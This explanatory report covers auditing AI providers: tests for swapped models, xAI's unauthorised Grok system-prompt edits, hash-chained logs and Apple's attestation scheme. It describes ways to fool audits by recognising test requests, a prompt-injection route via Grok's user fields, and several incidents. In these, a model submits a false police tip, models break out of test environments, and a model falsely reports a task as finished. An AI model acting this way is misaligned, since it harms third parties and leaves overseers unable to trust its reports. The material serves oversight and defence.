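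The test's power in the last row stayed at zero when the sample was doubled to 400 requests, and reached only 7% even with a quarter of all requests swapped. The same older model was fairly easy to detect when it came from an outside provider, so the way the developer's platform served it must have hidden the difference. The platform's default settings may have limited the older model to predictable words that the new model would also be likely to produce, but this is a guess.

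A provider that forgets to upgrade some of its servers, or delays the upgrade to save money, will serve the previous release under the new name. The same mismatch occurred between o1's tested and released checkpoints, except that here the customer has no system card to check it against.

API-TAIL's low false-alarm rates also depend on which settings the auditor includes in the calibration. When the team left out penalties, false alarms at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. The 26 endpoints do not include ten that used heavier quantisation, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. One of these ten, whose provider publicly documents its system prompt, failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. Such a result would give a customer good reason to ask the provider about its settings, but not to accuse it of fraud.

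### When a provider swaps only a few requests

A test can detect a swap only if at least one probe reaches the substitute model. Suppose a provider sends a random 1% of requests to a substitute and an auditor sends 200 probes. Each probe has a 0.99 chance of reaching the genuine model, so the chance that all 200 do is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, even a perfect test would pass the provider. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 probes, in line with the 3/*n* rule for rare failures.

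Real tests do worse because they cannot recognise every swapped reply. If 1% of replies are swapped and only half of those look odd, the chance of seeing no odd swapped replies among 200 probes is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. API-TAIL also requires more than one odd reply, since honest services produce some too. With a threshold of 5, it requires at least six. At 1% substitution, 200 probes contain two swapped replies on average, and the chance of six or more is below 2%.

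*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) derives a similar rule, in which the number of probes needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests swapped. Its audit, IRIS, asks the API for random digits or coin flips, because each model's answers are biased in a distinctive way. IRIS uses a pilot study on known models to set the number of probes, and it estimates the share of requests the provider is swapping. When the substitute was in its library, the estimate was within four percentage points of the true share. For pairs of models that the pilot had shown to be distinguishable, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

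A provider that swaps the model on 1% of requests saves at most 1% of its running costs, so it has little financial reason to commit fraud on that scale. But swaps may be concentrated at certain times. If a provider reroutes requests only when its servers are overloaded, an audit run when demand is low could miss every swap, while a customer who works at peak hours gets the substitute every day. Auditors should spread their probes over the hours when customers use the service.

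### Providers that recognise a test

Sending more probes does not help if the provider can tell which requests are tests. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare each incoming request with a list of well-known benchmark questions, use the genuine model to answer any that are similar, and give other customers a cheaper model. The auditor would then see only genuine replies, so a pass would not show which model those customers receive.

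Providers can recognise some tests more easily than others, because few ordinary customers ask for hundreds of random digits or repeat the same question ten times. Wang and colleagues showed that a provider could also train a substitute to pass. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 of their tasks, and it passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. They recommend keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. The rank-based test and API-TAIL send ordinary questions once each, which makes them much harder to recognise by wording. A provider could still identify an auditor by its account or payment details, or give every new customer the genuine model for the first month.

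A customer can avoid this problem by testing replies it has already received, which the provider can no longer change. API-TAIL needs only the prompts and the returned text, so in principle the customer could score a random sample from its own logs. It would have to recalibrate the threshold for the kind of prompts it sends, and Mei and colleagues have tried the method only on prompts they chose.

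The company would also need a copy of the model, which rules out closed models. For a closed model sold through a reseller, an auditor can compare the reseller's API with the developer's official one. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, and all nine passed. If the developer is the provider, the auditor has no independent reference. The auditor can compare today's replies with ones saved earlier. This may show that something has changed, but not which version the developer's safety report described.

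In 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no "universally applicable and robust software-based method" lets users reliably detect substitution by a determined provider. They found the strongest evidence in log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word, but a provider can withhold these or supply genuine ones to suspected auditors. Tests published since then are better at catching careless or partial swaps, and they cost little enough for any business customer to run. The conclusion still holds, because a provider can defeat these tests by treating auditors differently.

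Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor prepare a secret statistical mark for each model, which the provider's system adds to the summary of the model's reasoning. The auditor can later check for the mark using only the summary. But if a provider generates summaries and answers separately, the mark doesn't show which model produced the answer. Cai and colleagues favour remote attestation of the model by the provider's hardware.

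## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

A company can change how a chatbot behaves by changing the instructions it gives the model, without replacing the model itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain three such changes to its chatbot Grok in 2025. Grok answers questions on its own website and replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, when someone tags it.

### A few lines before every conversation

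The provider's software puts the system prompt, its standing instruction to the model, in front of whatever the user types. The prompt gives the model its name, tools and tone, and sometimes what to say about a subject. One added sentence can shift the answers in every conversation as soon as the servers load it, while the model's parameters and their hash stay the same. *Make The Prompt Public*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contrasts this with the weeks or months it often takes to change a model's values through further training. It also describes how Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of black and brown Nazi soldiers in 2024 because a line in its prompt called for varied genders and ethnicities.

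Companies also edit prompts to make urgent repairs, and a harmful edit can go through the same channel. In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found that it named Donald Trump when they asked who deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added a line to the prompt to stop such answers while it looked for the cause.

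### February 2025

The same week, users on X noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt: “ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation.” In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change “without asking anyone at the company for confirmation”. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI, that Musk was not involved, that the system was “working as it should”, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

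Babuschkin had a point about openness, since users could read the offending line and quote it to the company. But the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, which he described as a precaution against the text appearing in ordinary answers. The Decoder also reports that reviewers missed the edit before a larger update went live, which would mean that xAI did have a review but one bad line got through among many others.

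Two later accounts, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, date this incident to February 2024. The year must be a mistake, because the edit affected Grok 3, which xAI had just released when Nolan wrote in February 2025.

### May 2025

On 14 May Grok began telling users about “white genocide” in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. One user got such a reply after sending a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting the replies first. X then appears to have deleted them, leaving outsiders with only screenshots.

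xAI responded the next day. In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, it said that somebody had made an “unauthorized modification” to the prompt of the reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, and had got around the company's review process. xAI gave the time in “PST”, although California was on daylight time, so anyone matching the statement to server logs would have to allow for an hour's error.

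xAI did not say who had made the change, and it blamed an employee only by implication, when it promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The phrase “rogue employee” comes from Grok's own replies about the affair, which are not evidence of what happened inside the company.

The wording of the edit also comes only from Grok. When users asked, Grok produced an instruction to “accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real”, even when answering unrelated questions. The instruction fits Grok's behaviour, but a model can also invent an instruction that fits, and the AI Futures Project warns that the text may be inaccurate. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing the edit. Because it did not, nobody outside the company could tell whether the same instruction explained why, on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

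### July 2025

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself “MechaHitler”. The first suspected cause was a line in the published prompt that told Grok to “not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect”, provided they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had added the line over the weekend and removed it that Tuesday.

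xAI gave a different cause late on the Friday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's statement, and *Groks instructies*, a personal web page in Dutch, reproduces more of it. xAI said that an update to code “upstream” of the bot, separate from the model, had added a set of outdated instructions to what Grok received. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. That is 16 hours and 13 minutes, which agrees with the 16 hours xAI gave as the duration.

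xAI said it had found the lines responsible through “ablations”, experiments in which engineers remove parts of the instructions and see what changes. One line described Grok as “not afraid to offend people who are politically correct”. Another was an instruction to reply “just like a human” and keep the post engaging. The third was “Understand the tone, context and language of the post”, followed by an instruction to reflect that in the reply. Later in its explanation, xAI put “follow the tone and context” in quotation marks, but that wording does not appear in the instructions it listed. Although the paraphrase is fair, anyone searching old prompts for the quoted words would find nothing.

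xAI published no results from the experiments, so its diagnosis rests on its word. The timing supports it, since the published line had been in place since the weekend and the trouble peaked after the Monday night update. The software developer Ian Bicking raised a different doubt, which Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, the instructions may have set off the replies, but weak safety training made them possible.

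xAI said that someone had broken its rules in February and May, but it did not say so about the July update, which may have been authorised. Such a change is harder to prevent, because a rule about who may edit the prompt does not apply to an engineer who accidentally revives old instructions while changing other code.

### Review and round-the-clock monitoring

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

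Review of this kind depends on separation of duties: the person who writes an edit can't also approve it and put it into service. xAI already had a review process in May, but evidently it could be bypassed. It would be safer if the servers rejected any prompt that lacked a second employee's digital signature. The record of each edit should include the exact words added or removed, the author, the approver, the reason, the tests run and the time it went live. To allow a faster response in emergencies, one employee could be permitted to switch the bot off or restore the previous approved prompt alone, but not to add new instructions. With staff on duty all night, a second reviewer would be available even at 3:15 a.m.

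The July incident was an early test of the monitoring. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but did not give the hour. The bot therefore stayed on for more than three hours after staff noticed, and for about seven if they noticed at eight. They may have needed some of that time to confirm that the fault was widespread, but they could have switched the bot off before finding the cause.

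xAI also described its tests before release. It checks a new model by itself, then connects it to the bot and tests the two together, including the bot's system prompt. Those results would have said little about the July update, because the outdated lines were not part of the prompt that xAI had tested. The test has to use the complete text that reaches the model, and engineers have to repeat it when they change any code that can add to that text.

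### What a Git history proves

GitHub is built on Git, a program that records versions of files. Each saved version, called a commit, contains the files, a message, an author's name, a date and the identifier of the commit before it. The commit's identifier is a hash of all these, so the commits form a hash chain. Changing an old version therefore changes its identifier and all later ones, and anyone who had downloaded the history before the change could see the difference.

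A Git history is therefore good evidence of what each published version contained and the order in which the versions came. For example, a week after the MechaHitler replies, xAI announced that it had adjusted Grok 4's prompt because the model was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) found the new line in the commits. It required answers based on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. He also found that xAI had added an instruction about Grok's identity to another file and later extended it by three words.

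The dates are weaker evidence, because the person who makes a commit can set them. In April 2026 Willison turned Anthropic's published prompts into a Git history with what he openly called “fake git commit dates”, so that readers could browse the changes in order (*54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). The author's name is also unverified unless the commit carries a digital signature. The owner of a repository (the folder of files and their history) can also replace the whole history, and only somebody with an older copy would notice. A dated copy held by an outsider guards against both false dates and replaced histories.

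The repository's history also does not go back to the incident that prompted its publication. A commenter on isaacfrond's May 2025 forum post, *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, pointed out that the repository began with a single commit. It does not include the February and May edits, and heise online found nothing in the published prompts that would have pushed Grok towards a political view.

A commit also does not show that xAI's servers use the published text. In its July statement, xAI blamed lines that had never appeared in the repository. Relying on the public record, Willison had guessed on 10 July that the published "politically incorrect" line was at fault, and he corrected himself two days later. He called xAI's manual updates inadequate and asked the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would have helped in July only if the software had published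 the text after the upstream code had added to it. Proving that a server runs the published software requires a different mechanism, such as Apple's public log for its AI servers.

### Templates with blanks

xAI publishes its prompts as templates, which other software completes for each conversation. The excerpt that the AI Futures Project quotes contains two switches, named disable_search and enable_memory. If search is on, the completed prompt includes a line that tells Grok it can search the web and X. If memory is on, it includes instructions about earlier conversations. These two switches alone give four possible prompts, and ten would give 1,024. A reader of the template can list the possibilities but can't tell which one a particular user received.

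Blanks that other software fills with text are more of a problem than switches, which choose between passages that anyone can read. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Willison recounts that an attacker could use this to write hidden instructions that took effect only for certain people, for example by changing a place name in answers to users in the United States. Two people could therefore ask the same question under the same template and get different answers.

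Suppose a template has a blank called “extra guidance”, which is filled from a settings database. The blank is empty on Monday. On Tuesday an employee enters “Treat criticism of our founder as unreliable”, and on Thursday deletes it. The template itself never changes, so its Git history records neither edit, even though the bot ran for two days with much the same instruction as Grok did in February 2025.

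To close this gap, a company would have to treat the values that fill the blanks as part of the prompt, with the same review and dated history. It should also log the completed text for each reply. A single hash of the whole text would help outsiders little, because a user's name or today's date would give every conversation a different hash. Separate hashes for the template, each block of added guidance and the personal details would let an auditor check that two users received the same guidance without reading their data. The company could then publish every block that isn't personal.

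Even a complete prompt does not fully explain Grok's answers. In April 2025, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected changes to the model itself or to how the system chose its answers. Babuschkin replied “Good point” when someone asked for openness about those controls too.

### The repository in late 2026

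In May 2025 xAI promised that the public could review “every prompt change”. In late September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, though the company had updated three other repositories on 10 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic summary of the repository, describes it as “actively updated” but also lists the last commit as six months old.

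xAI kept releasing models after it last updated the prompts in the repository. The news list on its *Grok Voice 3.0* page dates Grok 4.6 to 12 August 2026, almost nine months after that update. Grok 4.6 may still use some of the old wording, but readers can't confirm this from the repository, so the files are a stale record of Grok's current instructions. xAI broke its promise unless it went ten months without changing a single prompt.

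Ratings based on the repository have become outdated along with it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts, but by April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products.

The lines from July 2025 remain the clearest known difference between Grok's published and running prompts, and outsiders learned of them from xAI. Outsiders can look for other differences by asking Grok to recite its instructions and comparing the result with the repository. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, defended this method, saying that models are very good at repeating text they have just received and that people using different tricks recover the same prompt. Another objected that a hidden instruction could tell the model to recite a decoy. If many users recover the same text,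 the model is not inventing it at random, but it could still be reciting a decoy.

Attempts to make a model reveal its prompt can give uncertain results. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt, which seemed to contradict Babuschkin's earlier post, “We do not protect our system prompts for a reason.” He had since deleted the post, but it survived in a screenshot. Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that the fragments Grok 4 Heavy did show might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

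The AI Futures Project expects the law to deter companies from publishing false prompts, especially if it also protects employees who report them. That is reasonable for deliberate fraud, which would require several people to keep a secret. Legal deterrence helps less when nobody updates the repository, because every file in it may be a genuine old prompt. Labelling each file with the product that used it and the dates when its use began and ended would at least let readers see that a prompt was out of date.

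## Tamper-evident logs for AI decisions and agents

To find out what an AI system did on a particular day, an investigator needs the log that its software wrote at the time, because a published prompt describes only what the company meant to run. The log matters most for agents, models that take actions such as sending emails or paying invoices, because one action can depend on a dozen earlier steps that leave no trace in the result. The company that runs the agent usually keeps the log as well, and after an accident it may want to change a few lines. With a hash chain, an auditor can detect some of these changes, but not all.

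### Tampering with a five-entry chain

A hash chain gives each log entry a hash that depends on the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the text of the *i*-th entry, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each later hash is calculated using the one before it, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log. To check the chain, an auditor's software recalculates each hash in turn and compares it with the stored one.

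This invented log, with hashes cut to four characters, belongs to an agent that pays a firm's bills:

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent starts, model version 2.3 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:01 Reads supplier's invoice for £9,000 | 7c02 |
| 3 | 09:02 Accepts a new bank account from an email | e95b |
| 4 | 09:03 Pays £9,000 into the new account | 13d8 |
| 5 | 11:40 Supplier reports that no money has arrived | b6c7 |

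After the complaint, someone at the firm changes entry 3 to “Manager confirms a new bank account”. The auditor's software recalculates the entry's hash and gets 5f1a instead of e95b, so the check fails there. Replacing the stored hash with 5f1a only moves the failure to entry 4, because the agent's software calculated entry 4's hash, 13d8, from e95b.

Deleting entries 4 and 5 works better. Each hash depends only on what came before it, so the first three hashes are still correct and the check passes, even though the log no longer records the payment or the complaint.

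A more thorough forger changes entry 3 and recalculates everything after it, so the last three hashes become 5f1a, 20ce and 88d4. Each matches the text beside it, and the check passes again. A computer can do this to 100,000 entries in seconds. Digital signatures on the entries would stop an intruder who lacks the firm's private key, but not the firm itself.

### Anchoring the chain outside

The remedy is anchoring, which means regularly storing the latest hash, ideally with the number of entries, where the log's keeper cannot change it. Suppose the firm sent its auditor "5 entries, b6c7" at noon, before anyone tampered with the log.

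| What the forger does | Check of the chain alone | Check against the noon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Alters entry 3 | Fails at entry 3 | Fails |
| Deletes entries 4 and 5 | Passes | Fails: 3 entries, ending in e95b |
| Alters entry 3 and recalculates every later hash | Passes | Fails: log ends in 88d4 |

An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the firm had last sent a hash at 10:00, the auditor would hold “4 entries, 13d8”, and the firm could delete the supplier's complaint without anyone noticing. A firm that anchors once a day can delete up to a day's entries this way.

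An anchor also offers less protection if only the firm keeps it. A timestamp authority returns its token to whoever asked for it, so a firm with the only copy can throw away the last token along with the last entries. A fixed timestamping schedule would expose the missing token, but the firm could also keep two versions of the log, have both timestamped every day, and later produce the one it prefers. To prevent this, the firm has to send its hashes to a named outsider who keeps them, or to a public log like the one Apple runs for its AI servers. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, warns that even the operator of a public log could rebuild it with different contents, and suggests anchoring that log elsewhere too.

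### From a conclusion back to its sources

Several designs published in 2026 build on the hash chain. The only published tests of the four discussed next were run by the papers' authors on cases they chose, and one of the papers reports no measurements.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library for reviewers tracing a conclusion to the evidence behind it. Each log entry lists the earlier entries it relied on and is one of six types: a source, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision or a person's sign-off. For example, a reviewer can follow the links from the decision “Q3 revenue = $4.2M” back to a step that added up the quarter's figures, and from there to the original ledger file. The log can store a hash of that file instead of its contents to keep confidential data out, but an auditor can then identify the file only if somebody has kept a copy.

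The library records the links the programmer supplies. If the model also read a document the programmer didn't list, the trail will omit it but still look complete.

Nakrani ran 2,000 random trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, and the check detected every change. The deletions probably did not include the last entry of a chain, because a chain without its last entry still passes the check. Nakrani does not discuss this case, but he acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain, and he leaves anchoring to future work.

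Hashing made recording an entry 93 times slower, increasing the time from 0.24 to 22.42 microseconds, but this hardly matters when a model takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to answer. Checking 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

### The moment a record is safe

Nakrani's timings do not show whether an entry would survive a power cut. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and copies it to the disk a little later. If an agent acts and the machine crashes before the data reaches the disk, the record of the action is lost.

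Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, builds a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2 around this problem. It checks each request to an AI system against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt, which states whether the record is “durable”. In buffered mode the receipt comes back at once and is marked as not durable. In the two synchronised modes, the software first waits for the operating system to confirm that it has finished writing. Beshane measured the cost on one Apple computer, with four requests running in parallel:

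| Mode | Typical time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no log | Under 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Full synchronisation | 16.0 ms | 244 |

At the buffered speed, a crash that wiped out one second of unwritten data would erase the records of about 27,000 decisions. Waiting for the disk prevents this but makes the system over 100 times slower. More parallel requests don't help, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight parallel requests, the wait doubled to about 32 milliseconds. A single user would hardly notice this delay next to the model's response time, but a service that makes thousands of decisions a second would need several logs or would have to decide which records it could risk losing.

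After a crash, the software discards an incomplete last record but will not open a log with a gap in its numbering. Reading and checking 100,000 records took about one second.

The receipts also help expose deleted records. A customer who keeps one can later demand the matching record, much as the upload confirmation in McGee's Tesla showed that the company had received the crash data. But if nobody kept a receipt or an anchor, the operator could restore an older copy of the log and pass every check. RuntimeGuard-AI also can't log requests that bypass it, and it accepts the model name and time that the calling software supplies. If a provider served version 2.2 under the label 2.3, the log would therefore record 2.3 with a valid signature.

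Beshane acknowledges that an earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. For the second version, the test program hashed every relevant source file and every raw result, and would have rejected the results if the code had changed during the run. That ties the figures to a particular version of the software, but they still come from one machine and one simple text-matching policy.

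### Approvals in the same chain

Ojewale and colleagues propose a ledger in which training and deployment tools write their own entries. Staff use a separate command to add approvals, waivers (permission to skip a normal control) and formal statements, for example about a dataset's licence. Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reason, the model or deployment it applies to, and any conditions. An organisation can then set rules that cover both kinds of entry, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. In the invented bank's case, the committee approved version 2.2 but the engineers released 2.3, and software could have detected the mismatch on the day of the release.

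A shared chain also fixes the order of events. A manager who forgot to approve a release can type yesterday's date into an approval today, but the entry will still come after the deployment in the chain. To move the entry, someone would have to recalculate the later hashes, and an anchor would expose the change.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a working Python library to show that the idea is practical, but they did not measure its speed or test it against tampering. They also overstate what the basic check can do when they write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or “truncated” it. A shortened chain still passes the check, as the bill-paying agent's log shows. They suggest outside anchoring as an option, which would support the claim for everything up to the latest anchor.

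### Work that a later change makes invalid

An intact, approved record can still go stale when somebody replaces a policy or fact behind it. MATRIX, the system in *Correct Is Not Governed*, links each task to the versions of the policies and facts it relied on. When a new version arrives, MATRIX marks the dependent tasks and their proofs of completion as stale and orders replacements. The old entries stay in the log, so a reader can see what people relied on at the time.

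Jesus Salas, who designed MATRIX, tested it on a simulated six-task approval of a new supplier. A new privacy policy changed the evidence needed for one task, the supplier's data agreement. In each of three runs, MATRIX repeated only that task, while a comparison system with no record of the links repeated all six, for totals of 3 and 18. Both ended with up-to-date files, so MATRIX saved work without improving the result. The saving also depends on complete links, because a task with a missing link would stay marked as current even when it was out of date.

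In another test, the model reported that it had finished the data agreement without the required evidence. The comparison system accepted the report and closed the case in all three runs, even though the model had reviewed its own plan beforehand. A "task complete" log entry would have been authentic and unaltered but wrong. MATRIX kept the task open only because it required separate proof.

Salas tested MATRIX's rule for spotting incomplete case files on 30 new files that AI models had prepared and reviewed. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete files, but it also blocked all 7 complete ones. Salas then revised the rule and tested it on the same 30 files plus 10 more. This was not a fresh test, because he had already seen the results for the first 30, but the revised rule still let through only 3 of the 20 complete files. Staff who face that many false alarms will soon look for a way round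 the rule, which would leave the organisation with less control than before.

### Events that never reach the log

All these designs protect entries already in the log. Omission is harder to detect, as the missing week in the invented bank's log showed. Anchoring can expose the deletion of entries, but it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, proposes a partial answer, designed in detail for AI tools that lawyers use. The software logs an attempt when a request arrives and an outcome when it finishes. Every attempt must have exactly one outcome, so for each type of work

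attempts = successes + refusals + errors.

Each outcome is also linked to its attempt. Without that link, an attempt with no outcome and another with two would cancel out in the totals. The checking software normally allows 60 seconds for work in progress, and never more than 300, before it treats a missing outcome as a violation.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 940, refuses 38 and fails on 22. If somebody deletes three embarrassing answers, the log has 1,000 attempts but only 997 outcomes, and the links identify the three questions. But if the software never logged ten of the questions it answered, the log has 990 attempts, 930 answers, 38 refusals and 22 errors, so the totals balance and every link is correct. Relabelling the three answers as errors would also escape this check, because 937 + 38 + 25 is still 1,000.

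Yamakawa's claim that the rule "prevents selective logging" is too strong. In the draft's security section, Yamakawa concedes that an insider could suppress events before the log is anchored, or invent errors to make the totals balance, and recommends comparing the log with other records, such as the web server's list of requests. That is good advice, but the same company often runs the web server, so records held by outsiders, like the vendor's invoice in the bank's case, are better evidence. Another option is to send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that somebody else operates and that numbers each request. The auditor would then have a count that does not depend on the agent's software, provided the agent has no other route to the internet.

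The draft's lowest level, Bronze, requires a hash chain and a signature on every entry, but not the completeness rule or anchoring. Silver adds both, with daily anchoring, and Gold requires hourly anchoring. A company that advertises a log built to this draft should therefore say which level the log meets.

The draft also gives conflicting instructions for calculating the hashes. Its list of definitions says to remove the name of the signature method from an entry before hashing, but its main instructions say to keep it. Two programmers who followed different passages would get different hashes for the same entry, and one's checking software would report tampering throughout the other's unaltered log.

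No standards body has adopted these rules. Yamakawa's document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation behind many of the internet's technical rules. Such a draft is not an IETF standard, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF's status page names Yamakawa's company, AILEX (2026), as the author and lists the draft as expired in September 2026. Kamimura's document is a separate individual draft, dated 21 July 2026. Its list of changes describes that revision as an editorial refresh to prevent expiry, with no technical changes to the framework, so the ideas are older than the date suggests.

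### A false tip that took 81 days to surface

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police saying that such cases “involve real victims, grieving families”.

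Anthropic described the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anderson reports that the company also disclosed a case in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic could state the date, the model and the task in the Philadelphia case, so it must have had records. A hash chain would not have shortened the delay, because nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the records. A completeness rule applied to whole tasks might not have helped either, since the log could have shown one task attempted and one task completed. The tip would have stood out only if the log had listed the form submission as a separate action.

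Anthropic's earlier searches had also begun late. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic started reviewing its cybersecurity tests after its rival OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which it had. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The records had therefore existed for months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search them.

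A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At two minutes each, one person would need about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read the 141,006 runs alone. The 481 million transcripts would take about 16 million hours, so software has to do most of the reading. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000 would leave staff with about 48,000 false alarms to review.

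A filter also finds only the kind of event it is designed to detect. The cases in the July review involved models that should not have been on the internet. Haiku was meant to be using web pages, so a search for models that had escaped from offline tests would probably have missed it. The police had the tip, but Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, describes the model as posing as a person, which would have made it hard to trace the tip to a test at an AI company.

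Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's searches found everything, because the company holds the transcripts and chose the search methods. If it had anchored its logs from the start, an outside auditor could at least confirm that nobody had removed anything since, and then run a different search on the same records.

A developer could find such cases much sooner if its software listed every form, upload and payment that a model sends to an outside address, and a named employee had to clear the list each day. The log should also record the employee's decision and how long it took. Yamakawa's draft has a version of this for law firms, which flags any approval that a lawyer gives within ten seconds of the AI's output. That would expose someone who clicks through a list without reading it, but they could avoid the flag by waiting slightly longer.

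## Apple's public log of the software on its AI servers

Apple runs Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. A device first checks which software a PCC server has loaded, and sends the request only if that software is in a public log. xAI, by contrast, published Grok's prompts without giving anyone a way to confirm that its servers were using them.

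The check has to be automatic because users rarely know when PCC is involved. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone. They found that the device chooses between its own model and PCC in the background. For example, it proofread text itself but sent text to PCC to be summarised. Users had no setting to keep everything on the device.

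### From a new release to a refused request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of the design, describes these steps:

1. Apple builds a release of the server software and computes hashes of its code, known as measurements.
2. Apple enters the measurements in an append-only public log and publishes the software so that researchers can examine it.
3. As a server starts up, it loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. It then produces a remote attestation, a signed statement of the measurements of everything it has loaded. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, guards the server's keys so that nobody can copy them out.
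4. The device compares the attested measurements with the log. It encrypts its request so that only servers with matching measurements can decrypt it.

A server running unlisted software therefore can't read a request even if it receives one. When one PCC server passes work to another, the first checks the second's attestation on the device's behalf, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide, captured around July 2026.

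Unlike the tests for swapped models, this check applies to every request from every customer, so there are no separate auditor requests for Apple to recognise. The check must cover the model's parameters as well as the code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack called Sleepy Pickles, which replaces a model's parameters as the software loads them. Apple says it protects its model files in the same way as its code.

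PCC's servers are a kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can attest to the code it runs. Cloud companies often use a TEE to protect one virtual machine on a shared computer, but Apple's attestation covers all the code on the server, which leaves fewer places to hide a program that copies requests.

Apple may publish the software up to 90 days after it logs the measurements. Until it does, devices may accept a release that nobody outside Apple can examine. But Apple can't later publish a harmless substitute in its place, because the substitute's hash would not match the log.

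### How a phone searches the log

Public logs of this kind began with web certificates, which browsers rely on to confirm that a key belongs to, say, a particular bank. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which a site's owner can spot a certificate that should not exist. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) says that browsers are intended to eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs. PCC applies the same rule to server software.

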